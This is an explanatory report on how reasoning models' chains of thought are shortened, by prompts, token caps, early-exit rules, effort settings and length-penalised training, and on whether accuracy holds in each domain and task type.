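# Shortening the reasoning of large language models: is ability preserved in every domain and programming language?

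## What is being shortened, and why?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate working, usually called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. The trace often runs to thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Users wait for it and usually pay for it, whether or not they see it. Researchers and AI companies have developed many ways to shorten it, known collectively as reasoning compression. Many of these methods reportedly cut its length by a third to four fifths with average accuracy unchanged. It is much less settled whether a model also keeps its ability in each kind of task, from contest mathematics to writing programs in a less common language.

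### Tokens and chains of thought

OpenAI describes tokens in its price list as small units of information that its models process and generate. In English a token is usually a short word or part of a longer one. A language model produces them one at a time. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, write the process as

$$y^{k+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y^{\le k})$$

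Here *x* is the prompt and *y* with its index is the text so far. The model draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on both, and it stops when it draws an end token.

The model can therefore use everything it has already written when it works out the next step. Suppose a question gives the price of a pack of 3 pens and asks what 12 pens cost. Once the model has written that 12 pens make 4 packs, it can multiply the pack price by 4. A model that answers at once has to work out the price without writing any intermediate steps.

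Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, uses "reasoning" to mean that the model outputs an intermediate trace which works through the task step by step, and warns against taking the word literally to mean that the model reasons as people do. The output usually consists of this trace, between a pair of markers, and then a solution that summarises it and gives the answer. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in the trace alone.

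### How reasoning came to run to thousands of tokens

OpenAI released o1, the model that made the approach widely known, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more time spent reasoning on each question. On a hard school mathematics exam, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. The announcement's charts plot accuracy against computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further step in accuracy required multiplying the computing power.

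About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, and R1, which went through further stages to make its text readable and its answers useful for general requests. The reward for R1-Zero had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right. A rule compared mathematical results with known solutions, and test cases checked programs. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the markers. Neither part depended on what the reasoning contained or how long it was.

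The arithmetic shows why length could grow freely. For each question the training system drew 16 responses and compared each response's reward *r* with those of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then made responses with a positive *A* more probable and those with a negative *A* less probable. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are right, that all 16 have the correct format, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right response of 900 tokens gets the same +1.73 as one of 9,000 tokens. The formula does not penalize length, so if responses that include a second check are right slightly more often, second checks become more common despite the extra text.

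That fits what DeepSeek observed. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 edition of the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its responses grew steadily longer. At one stage of training, the model suddenly used the word "wait" more often, as it began to go back over its steps. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

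Small models now write at length too. In *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, generated an average of 2,208 tokens per grade-school word problem, 5,067 per competition mathematics problem and 8,861 per graduate-level science question.

### What the length costs

A model generates reasoning tokens in sequence, so each one adds to the waiting time. Each one also adds to the cost. Providers charge separate rates for input and output, and output costs more. Reasoning tokens typically count as output, according to Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many companies' models, though billing varies by provider.

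Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer to a question. The list price of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is $40 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. For speed, the example uses the 71 output tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and reports on its page for that earlier model.

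| | Full reasoning | Reasoning cut by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Answer tokens | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of output | $0.42 | $0.18 |
| Generation time | 148 seconds | 63 seconds |

The saving is 57% rather than 60% because the answer stays the same length. Over a million such questions, it comes to $240,000. The times are less precise than the prices, because another Artificial Analysis reading gave 54 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra, at which the full response would take 194 seconds. Responses can also be much longer. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* sets the limit at 128,000 output tokens, which would take half an hour to generate at 71 tokens per second and cost $6.40 at that model's price of $50 per million tokens.

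Providers charge a flat list price per token, but their costs per token rise with the length of the text. A model uses attention to relate each token to those before it, and Arora and Zanette point out that the computation this takes grows with the square of the length. The memory that holds the earlier tokens grows in proportion to the length. Companies therefore have reason to compete on brevity, and they do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, advertises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens". Many models also have effort settings, which let the user choose how much the model reasons.

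### Overthinking

Cheaper reasoning would be no bargain if all of it were needed. The case for compression is that some of it is not. Overthinking means continuing to reason after the text so far already suffices for the answer. An invented trace for the pens, at $2 a pack, shows the pattern:

> I need the price of 12 pens, and a pack of 3 costs $2. 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs, and 4 × $2 = $8. So the answer is $8. Wait, let me check that. One pen costs about $0.667, and 12 × $0.667 is about $8. Good. Alternatively, I can count up: 3 pens for $2, 6 for $4, 9 for $6, 12 for $8. Yes, the answer is $8.

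The third sentence of the trace already contains the answer, and more than half of the trace comes after that sentence without changing the answer. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 had the same fault and still reasoned too much on simpler questions.

The two rechecks were redundant because the model already had the correct answer, $8. Had it written 4 × $2 = $6, the same "Wait, let me check that" would have corrected the error. In traces from a larger Qwen3 model, Xiang and colleagues marked the earliest point at which the model could already produce the correct answer, and found that words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" often followed it. But marking that point requires knowing the correct answer, which nobody does when a user asks a new question. A compression method therefore has to guess, or train the model to guess, which rechecks are safe to drop, and their share may differ from one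 kind of task to another.

### Reasoning, answers and totals

Claims about "shorter output" can refer to different quantities. The chain of thought is often hidden from users. OpenAI, for example, chose to show a model-written summary of o1's reasoning instead of the raw text, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the unaltered text. Users therefore cannot judge the length of the reasoning from the summary.

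A model's visible answer and its hidden reasoning can differ greatly in length. A one-line reply may follow 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and a request for a brief reply may shorten only the reply. Research papers do not always distinguish the two. The token counts in Xiang and colleagues' tables cover everything the model generated for a question, and the training formula in Arora and Zanette's paper penalises the length of the whole response. This hardly matters in mathematics, where the final solution is usually much shorter than the reasoning. In programming, the answer may be a few hundred lines of code, in which case the percentage cut in total output understates or overstates the cut in reasoning.

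An agent is a model that works through a task over many turns, calling tools such as a compiler and reading the results before it continues. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used a third of the tokens of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when both ran in Codex, the company's coding agent. Shorter reasoning per turn could explain that figure, but so could fewer turns or less code. Shortening the reasoning in each turn also may not reduce the total. An agent that reasons for 1,000 tokens in each of 20 turns uses 20,000 reasoning tokens, and it uses just as many if compression halves the reasoning per turn but the agent then needs 40 turns.

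### The usual tests

Most of the evidence on compression comes from a few public tests. R1's scores show roughly how hard these tests are for a strong model from early 2025.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Each exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 problems.
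- MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics, most of them easier than AIME. R1 scored 97.3%.
- GPQA Diamond asks graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. R1 scored 71.5%.
- MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, including law, history and medicine. R1 scored 90.8%.
- LiveCodeBench takes problems from recent programming contests, which the model solves in Python. R1 scored 65.9% on problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

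The score for programming tasks is usually pass@1, the share of tasks for which the first generated program passes every test. In mathematics, papers use pass@1 for the share of problems solved in a single attempt. The number of attempts can change the score considerably. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64.

These tests are becoming outdated. The general index described in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* included GPQA Diamond among its nine components, but version 5.0 of that index leaves it out. Compression studies still use these tests, often on small open models that get many of the questions wrong. Qwen3-8B, for instance, scores 60.1% on GPQA Diamond with its full reasoning.

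### What "preserved in every domain" would mean

A domain is a class of tasks that has its own score, such as contest mathematics, graduate science or programs in Rust. Comparing the shortened model with its matched baseline shows what compression did in a domain. The matched baseline is the same model before compression, tested with the same prompts, settings and graders. The retention ratio is the shortened model's score divided by the baseline's score. A model that solved 80% of the tasks before compression and 76% after has a retention ratio of 0.95.

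Changing a model's training can raise its scores in some domains and lower them in others. In DeepSeek's published results, Dev1, an intermediate version of R1, scored far higher than R1-Zero on following instructions (71.7% against 46.6%) but far lower on AIME (59.0% against 77.9%). Within programming, Dev1 scored higher on LiveCodeBench (57.5% against 50.0%) but lower on Aider-Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages (6.7% against 12.2%). DeepSeek attributed the loss in reasoning to the small set of examples used at the start of Dev1's training. Compression did not cause this loss, but most compression methods that retrain a model also use a limited set of examples, often mathematical ones.

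A recent commercial release gives a looser parallel. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two models that OpenAI advertised as needing fewer output tokens, scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index. But it scored 14 points lower on one question-answering test in Artificial Analysis' coding index, where it more often left out key facts. Sol and its predecessor may differ in many ways besides reasoning length, so the drop cannot be attributed to brevity.

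Ability is preserved in every domain only if the retention ratio stays close to 1 in each one. An average near 1 is a weaker result, since a gain in mathematics can offset a loss in Rust. The acceptable margin depends on the use, and a tester should fix it before seeing the scores. How broadly a domain is defined also matters, because the score for "code" as a whole may hold steady while the score for one language falls. Nobody can test every domain, so any such finding covers only the tasks tested. The most informative tests are out-of-domain, using kinds of task that the compression training did not include.

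## How can reasoning be shortened without retraining the model?

Users and operators can shorten a chain of thought without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They can ask for brevity, limit the number of tokens, run software that stops the trace early, or choose a lower effort setting. Effort settings depend on special training, but the developer has already done it. Since the weights stay the same, lifting the restriction restores the model's full performance. The relevant measure in each domain is the model's performance under the restriction.

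### Instructions to be concise

The simplest method adds a sentence to the prompt. Concise CoT, from 2024, adds "Be concise", and a popular variant asks the model to write like a caveman, without articles or filler words. TALE first estimates how many tokens a question needs and then states that number in the prompt as a budget. Chain-of-Draft asks for only the essentials of each step. For the 12 pens, a draft might read:

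> 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. 4 × $2 = $8.

Xiang and colleagues tested TALE and Chain-of-Draft on Qwen3-14B. The table gives accuracy, with the average token count in brackets. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and AMC is a school contest that leads up to AIME.

| | Full reasoning | TALE | Chain-of-Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.2% (1,672) | 95.7% (1,241) | 85.7% (648) |
| MATH-500 | 95.4% (4,503) | 94.6% (4,484) | 75.2% (2,359) |
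| AMC | 97.5% (6,562) | 95.0% (6,623) | 72.5% (4,122) |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.7% (7,513) | 65.6% (7,138) | 51.0% (1,177) |

The model's output mostly did not keep to TALE's budgets. It was 26% shorter on the easiest problems, but about as long as before on the two harder sets of mathematics problems. Chain-of-Draft shortened the output but substantially reduced the model's ability, with a retention ratio of 0.89 on GSM8K and between 0.74 and 0.79 on the other three tests.

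Users can also prompt the model to skip its reasoning altogether, a method called NoThinking. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, this removed 78% of the tokens. The model kept 96% of its score on GSM8K but only 73% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

### Hard token budgets

A program can enforce a limit that the model would otherwise ignore. In budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025, the program counts tokens as the model writes. At the limit, it inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model continues from there. This suits a service that must answer by a deadline. Researchers also use nearly the same operation for measurement. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes giving a model the question and the first *B* tokens of its own reasoning trace, then closing the reasoning and asking for the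 answer.

When forced to answer, the model can only use what it has written so far. If the limit falls just after "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs", the model must do the last multiplication without writing it down, which is easy. But it may have to guess if the limit falls halfway through a long derivation.

No single token limit suits every kind of task. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, found that Qwen3-8B's responses averaged 5,640 tokens on MATH-500 and 18,342 on the 2025 AIME. A limit of 6,000 tokens would be slightly above the MATH-500 average but only about a third of the AIME average.

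Commercial services also have hard limits, but a model that reaches one may stop without answering. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, describes the `max_tokens` setting as a cap on reasoning and reply together. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning gives no reply, so the guide advises setting a large limit at high effort.

### Early exit

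Early-exit methods try to end each trace at a point that suits the question. While the model reasons, a program computes a score *s* from the question *x* and the trace so far, and stops the reasoning at the first moment when the score exceeds a threshold *λ*. In the notation of *Conformal Thinking* (2026):

$$s_t = u(x, r_{1:t}), \qquad \text{stop at the first } t \text{ with } s_t > \lambda$$

The methods differ mainly in the function *u*. DEER pauses at words such as "Wait", has the model write a trial answer and computes confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If the trial answer "$8" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.98 and 0.96, the confidence is 0.97. This is above a threshold of 0.95, so the trace could end there. Dynasor-CoT requests trial answers at fixed intervals and stops when three in a row agree. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models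 via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) uses how confidence changes over the trace. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains an additional predictor to detect whether the final answer has already appeared.

### A sufficiency check, step by step

Trial answers work best when the answer is short and has a fixed format. It is much harder to extract one for a long program or an essay. Xiang and colleagues' method, DTSR, avoids them by having the model judge whether its reasoning is sufficient:

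1. The model writes its trace as usual, while a program watches for words that often introduce a recheck, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But let me".
2. When one appears, the program checks whether the model has written at least 64 tokens since the last check. If it has not, the model carries on.
3. Otherwise the program puts the question and the trace so far into a separate prompt. The same model rates, from 0 to 100, its "confidence that the provided thought is sufficient to solve the question".
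4. If the score is 100, the program inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and the model writes its solution.
5. If the score is lower, the model resumes its trace where it left off.

In one programming example the scores were 50, 90 and 100. The response took 824 tokens, against 10,596 without the method.

Across five tests, DTSR cut the average output of three Qwen3 models by 29% to 35%. Average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. The results for Qwen3-8B show how unevenly the saving fell:

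| | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, DTSR | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.0% | 95.1% | 48% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 94.0% | 53% |
| AMC | 92.5% | 90.0% | 38% |
| OlympiadBench | 66.4% | 66.4% | 33% |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.1% | 59.6% | 10% |

Accuracy held up fairly well everywhere, but outputs on graduate-level science shrank only slightly. The AMC loss is less serious than it looks because each of the 40 problems is worth 2.5 points. DTSR more than halved the output on LiveCodeBench, with what Xiang and colleagues call minimal loss. They give only one example for open-ended questions, about how life would adapt to weaker gravity.

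A shorter trace does not guarantee a faster answer, because each check takes time. With Qwen3-14B on AMC, DTSR reduced the time per problem from 8.3 to 6.2 seconds. DEER raised it to 15.6 seconds, although it also shortened the output by about a third. Xiang and colleagues attribute part of that delay to DEER's software, which holds finished responses until the others are done.

Asking for the rating in the middle of the trace, instead of in a separate prompt, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 95.0% to 94.2% and lengthened the output from 2,247 to 3,254 tokens.

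### Searching for a shorter trace

SAGE, the method of Huang and colleagues, develops several traces side by side and lets the model's own probabilities choose among them. It ranks each partial trace by the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$\Phi(y_{\le k}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Here *π* is the probability the model gives to each token. A high *Φ* means the whole text so far, including its earlier steps, is likely under the model. In the basic version, SAGE keeps two partial traces. It samples four possible next steps for each, ranks the eight results and keeps the best two. It stops when a candidate step ends with the end-of-reasoning marker.

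Huang and colleagues first tested the idea in a version that extended four traces one token at a time. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 92% with 2,213 reasoning tokens, compared with 84% and 3,126 tokens for ordinary sampling. When the researchers ranked traces only by the probability of the newest token, reasoning shrank to 1,712 tokens and accuracy fell to 79%. Confidence in the whole trace therefore seems a better guide than confidence in the newest token. The size of the gain is less certain, because the ordinary sampling used a temperature of 1, which makes token choice more random than the 0.6 in Xiang and colleagues' tests and may have lowered the baseline.

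SAGE shortens the trace that the user receives but does not necessarily save computation. The basic version generates eight candidate steps for each round, so even if the final trace is half the usual length, the model generates about four times as much text as usual. Huang and colleagues then used SAGE during reinforcement learning so that a model could learn to write short traces in a single attempt.

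### When the stopping signal is wrong

A model can be confident in a wrong answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applied two common stopping rules to complete traces from five models on five benchmarks, and checked whether the trial answer was right at the first point where each rule would have stopped. The trial answer was wrong in 44% of cases on average with the confidence rule (a threshold of 0.95), and in 64% with the rule that three trial answers in a row must agree. On AIME problems, the rates were 69% and 83%.

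These figures overstate the harm, because the models would have got some of those problems wrong with full reasoning too. The confidence rule was also cruder than the usual version of DEER for Qwen3 models, which also requires the model to end its reasoning after the trial answer. Even so, the rules failed most often on the hardest mathematics, where stopping early can do the most harm.

A model may give a stable answer because it has solved the problem or because it is stuck. *Conformal Thinking* therefore adds a lower threshold for giving up on problems that the model seems unable to solve. It sets its thresholds by risk control, a statistical procedure that uses example questions to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. This guarantee normally holds only if later questions resemble the examples, so thresholds calibrated on algebra carry no guarantee for chemistry or Rust.

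The same doubt applies to methods without a formal guarantee. Xiang and colleagues compared score thresholds and checking intervals on MATH-500, where lower thresholds clearly reduced accuracy. They then used a threshold of 100 and an interval of 64 tokens for every test. Those values may be poor choices for a domain where the model rates its own reasoning less reliably.

### How effort settings work

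A model with effort settings has learned in training how much to reason at each level. According to Xiang and colleagues, the research methods L1 and Elastic Reasoning teach a model to adjust its reasoning to different token budgets by including length constraints in the training reward.

As a simplified example with named levels, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and each 1,000 tokens deducts 0.1 points when the prompt contains the word "low" but 0.01 when it contains "high". Suppose also that a 2,000-token trace is right 70% of the time and a 6,000-token trace 90%.

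| | Expected reward, 2,000 tokens | Expected reward, 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| High | 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 | 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84 |

Training teaches the model to write a short reasoning trace when the setting is "low" and a long one when it is "high", so afterwards the user only has to choose the setting. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the setting goes in a line of the system message, the text that comes before the user's prompt. For closed models, developers set a parameter in their request, and app users choose from a menu.

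Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026, offer five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI lists the same five for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also lists a sixth, "none", for some smaller models such as GPT-6.1 Terra.

An effort level does not fix the number of tokens a model uses. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and a model at low effort still reasons about sufficiently difficult problems. When Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, asked Fable 5.1 to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it used 1,998 tokens at low effort, 1,977 at medium and 2,612 at high. Anthropic also warns that the same level produces a different amount of reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5.5 than in Sonnet 5.

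Claude also makes fewer and terser tool calls at lower effort levels. Anthropic notes that in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. A lower score at low effort may therefore come from missing actions as well as shorter reasoning.

### Scores at each level

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels on its general index. The model scored 58 at low effort, using 13.1 million output tokens, and 66 at max, using 143.7 million. Low effort therefore kept 88% of the top score with 9% of the tokens. Going from xhigh to max raised the score by only one point, from 65 to 66, while the cost per task rose from $2.72 to $3.76.

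Other tests show much larger losses. GDPval-AA v2 rates professional work with Elo scores, which come from head-to-head comparisons. On this test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a spread of 407 points across the effort levels of Claude Opus 5. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the stronger side wins about 91% of the time.

The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) took Fable 5's scores from Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. On FrontierCode Diamond, a demanding programming test, Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max, a retention ratio of 0.37. GPT-5.5 gained little from additional effort, scoring between about 5% and 6% at every level. The highest effort level is not always best. On Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than max, according to a correction in Anthropic's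 *System Card* (2026).

Headline tables often omit such differences. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives each model's score at its highest available effort unless otherwise noted, but the default for developers is "high", two levels below "max". Anthropic advises developers to lower the effort level only where their own tests show that quality holds.

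## How are models trained to reason more briefly?

Further training can change a model's weights so that it writes shorter reasoning traces without any instruction, token limit or stopping program. If this training lowers performance, users cannot recover it by removing a restriction. Researchers use three main methods: reinforcement learning with a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer reasoning; fine-tuning on shortened traces; and training on pairs of longer and shorter continuations. Most researchers using these methods train on mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

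### A reward for short, correct answers

DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero gave a right answer the same score at any length. Arora and Zanette subtract a little for length:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y = y^*(x)\}\,\bigl(1 - \alpha f(y)\bigr), \qquad f(y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{LEN}(y) - \text{MEAN}(x)}{\text{STD}(x)}\right)$$

- *x* is the problem, *y* the model's response and *y\*(x)* the correct answer. The term **1**{…} is 1 if the response gives the correct answer and 0 if it does not.
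- LEN(*y*) is the number of tokens in the whole response.
- MEAN(*x*) and STD(*x*) are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct responses to the same problem.
- *σ(z)* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a single very long response cannot distort the reward.
- *α*, at least 0 and below 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose *α* is 0.2 and the model samples four responses to one problem. Three are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and one is wrong, with a length of 500. The correct responses have a mean length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of about 816. The shortest correct response is 1.22 standard deviations below the mean, so *f* is *σ*(−1.22) = 0.23 and the reward is 1 − 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.95. The training program decides how strongly to reinforce each response by subtracting the average reward of the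 other three from that response's reward. For the shortest correct response, this gives 0.95 − (0.90 + 0.85 + 0)/3 = 0.37.

| Response | *f* | Reward | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.23 | 0.95 | +0.37 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.85 | +0.23 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | not used | 0 | −0.90 |

The wrong response receives no extra reward for being the shortest, and every correct response receives at least 0.8, so a wrong response can never outscore a correct one by being shorter. The penalty also adapts to the problem. Correct responses of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens would receive the same three rewards, so the penalty is no larger for problems that need long reasoning.

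Arora and Zanette trained on 3,200 mathematics problems for only 100 steps. They used small open models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. These models are common in this research, and this report calls the one with 7 billion parameters "R1-Distill 7B". With *α* at 0.1, R1-Distill 7B's output on MATH-500 fell from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens and its accuracy fell by 1 point. With *α* at 0.2, its output on the 2024 AIME fell from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens and its accuracy fell by 2 points. The strongest penalty, 0.4, reduced accuracy more, probably because length fell too fast for the model to adapt.

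Outputs on both tests became shorter even with *α* at 0, so the penalty caused only part of the reduction. Compared with an *α* of 0, an *α* of 0.2 reduced the number of tokens by 77% on GSM8K but only 22% on AIME.

### Other ways to set the target

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They add a request such as "Think for 2,000 tokens." to each problem and train with one of two rewards:

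$$r_{\text{Exact}} = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - 0.0003\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|$$

$$r_{\text{Max}} = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} \cdot \text{clip}\bigl(0.0003\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\bigr)$$

Here *n* is the length of the response, and "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. L1-Exact deducts 0.3 points from the reward for each 1,000 tokens above or below the target. L1-Max uses the target as a soft upper limit and rewards correct responses that stay well under it.

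*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets a token limit during training and discards everything the model writes after it, so a correct answer that comes too late scores 0. It tightens the limit in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

In *ShorterBetter* (2025), Yi and Wang set the target length to that of the shortest correct response among eight sampled from the model, or to the average length if all eight are wrong. A correct answer earns 2 points, and a response loses 1 point for every 1,000 tokens it is above or below the target.

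*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2025) penalises length only on problems where all of the model's current responses are correct. Responses up to the median length receive no penalty, and the penalty then rises with length to one point for the longest response.

The table applies each reward to the four responses from the example. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

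| Reward | Correct, 1,000 | Correct, 2,000 | Correct, 3,000 | Wrong, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty relative to the mean, *α* = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| L1-Exact, target 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| L1-Max, target 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ThinkPrune, limit 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ShorterBetter | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Mastered problems only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

ShorterBetter sets no minimum score for correct answers, so a correct response of 4,000 tokens would score −1, below the wrong one. The last row contains no penalty because one response was wrong. If the model had given only the three correct responses, they would have scored 1, 1 and 0.

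### What these rewards achieved on mathematics

L1 kept to its length targets on mathematics with an average error of about 3%. L1-Max also matched the accuracy of the same model trained without a length target. But that comparison model was trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, whereas the original model was trained with a limit of 24,000. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that L1 would catch up with the original only if it were trained with longer limits. Developers have also used the approach to train commercial models. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with L1-Exact followed by about 100 with L1-Max.

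ThinkPrune's results depended on how much training the model had already received. The table shows the effect of all three rounds, with averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC and OlympiadBench.

| | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 56.8% → 57.4% | 29.4% → 27.1% | 10,355 → 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 65.7% → 63.2% | 40.3% → 36.5% | 5,914 → 3,370 |
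| QwQ-32B | 85.6% → 82.4% | 78.8% → 72.5% | 8,763 → 4,494 |

R1-Distill had only been trained to imitate R1's traces, so it could still gain from any kind of reinforcement learning. The other two models had already had reinforcement learning, and they lost accuracy. All three models had a retention ratio between 0.91 and 0.92 on AIME. This is close to the lowest ratio the method allows, because after each round Hou and colleagues consider only the versions that have lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on older AIME exams, then pick the one with the shortest output.

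In Yi and Wang's tests, ShorterBetter raised R1-Distill 7B's accuracy on AIME from 36.7% to 53.3% with 54% fewer tokens. Much of that gain is due to the low starting score. *Think Less, Locally* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured 50.8% for the same uncompressed model on the 2024 exam, with a cap of 32,768 tokens. Yi and Wang capped output at 16,000 tokens, which may have cut the uncompressed model off before it could finish some correct answers.

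Under the mastery rule, accuracy fell gradually as output got shorter. Li, Duo and colleagues trained MiMo-7B-RL, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. After 170 steps, its output was 19% shorter and its accuracy 0.3 points lower. After 385 steps, its output was 38% shorter and its accuracy 2.7 points lower. They recommend resuming ordinary training afterwards to recover the lost accuracy, but in their tests this also brought back most of the length. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 15 steps of compression cut output by 21%, then 145 steps of ordinary training restored the accuracy and left output 10% shorter than at the start. After a second cycle, the model was over a point more accurate than at the start, but its output was only 3% shorter.

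### Two stages of training

*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared many training recipes, using about 200,000 GPU hours. In most of them, the model could write up to 16,000 tokens but earned a point only for a correct response of at most 4,000. Training went through two stages under every reward compared. In the first, length adaptation, the average response shrank quickly, for example from 6,000 tokens to 2,000. In the second, reasoning refinement, length levelled off while accuracy kept changing and often recovered. A test at the end of the first stage can therefore show a drop in accuracy that more training would reduce.

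The token limit in the test matters just as much. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the best results came from an aggressive penalty used for Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With 32,000 tokens, accuracy under the same penalty collapsed. A tight limit favours models that write little, so a loss of ability may show up only when the limit is generous.

### The trap that short is correct

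Training contrasts the responses to a problem, so its effect depends on which responses the program includes. If the program ignored wrong responses instead of scoring them 0, only three of the four responses above would remain. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the two correct responses within the limit would score 1 and the correct 3,000-token response would score 0. Without the wrong 500-token response, the model could not learn from these data that a short response can be bad.

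Wu and colleagues call this the "short is correct" trap. When they ignored wrong responses in this way, the model's output shrank abruptly after about 400 steps, and the model stopped reasoning altogether. Much the same happened when they kept only short correct responses and long wrong ones.

When training ignored every response over the limit, long responses carried no penalty, and after about 200 steps the model began to write them again, mostly with wrong answers. Stopping every sample at 4,000 tokens was simpler and gave the best balance. It made failed responses closer in length to successful ones, which weakened the false link between being short and being right.

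### Other ways training fails

A badly chosen length penalty can give a less accurate model a higher reward. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. On GSM8K, its average response shrank from 78 to 29 tokens and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. At those averages, the expected reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. As a check on their method, Yi and Wang rewarded closeness to the shortest response regardless of correctness, and both length and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

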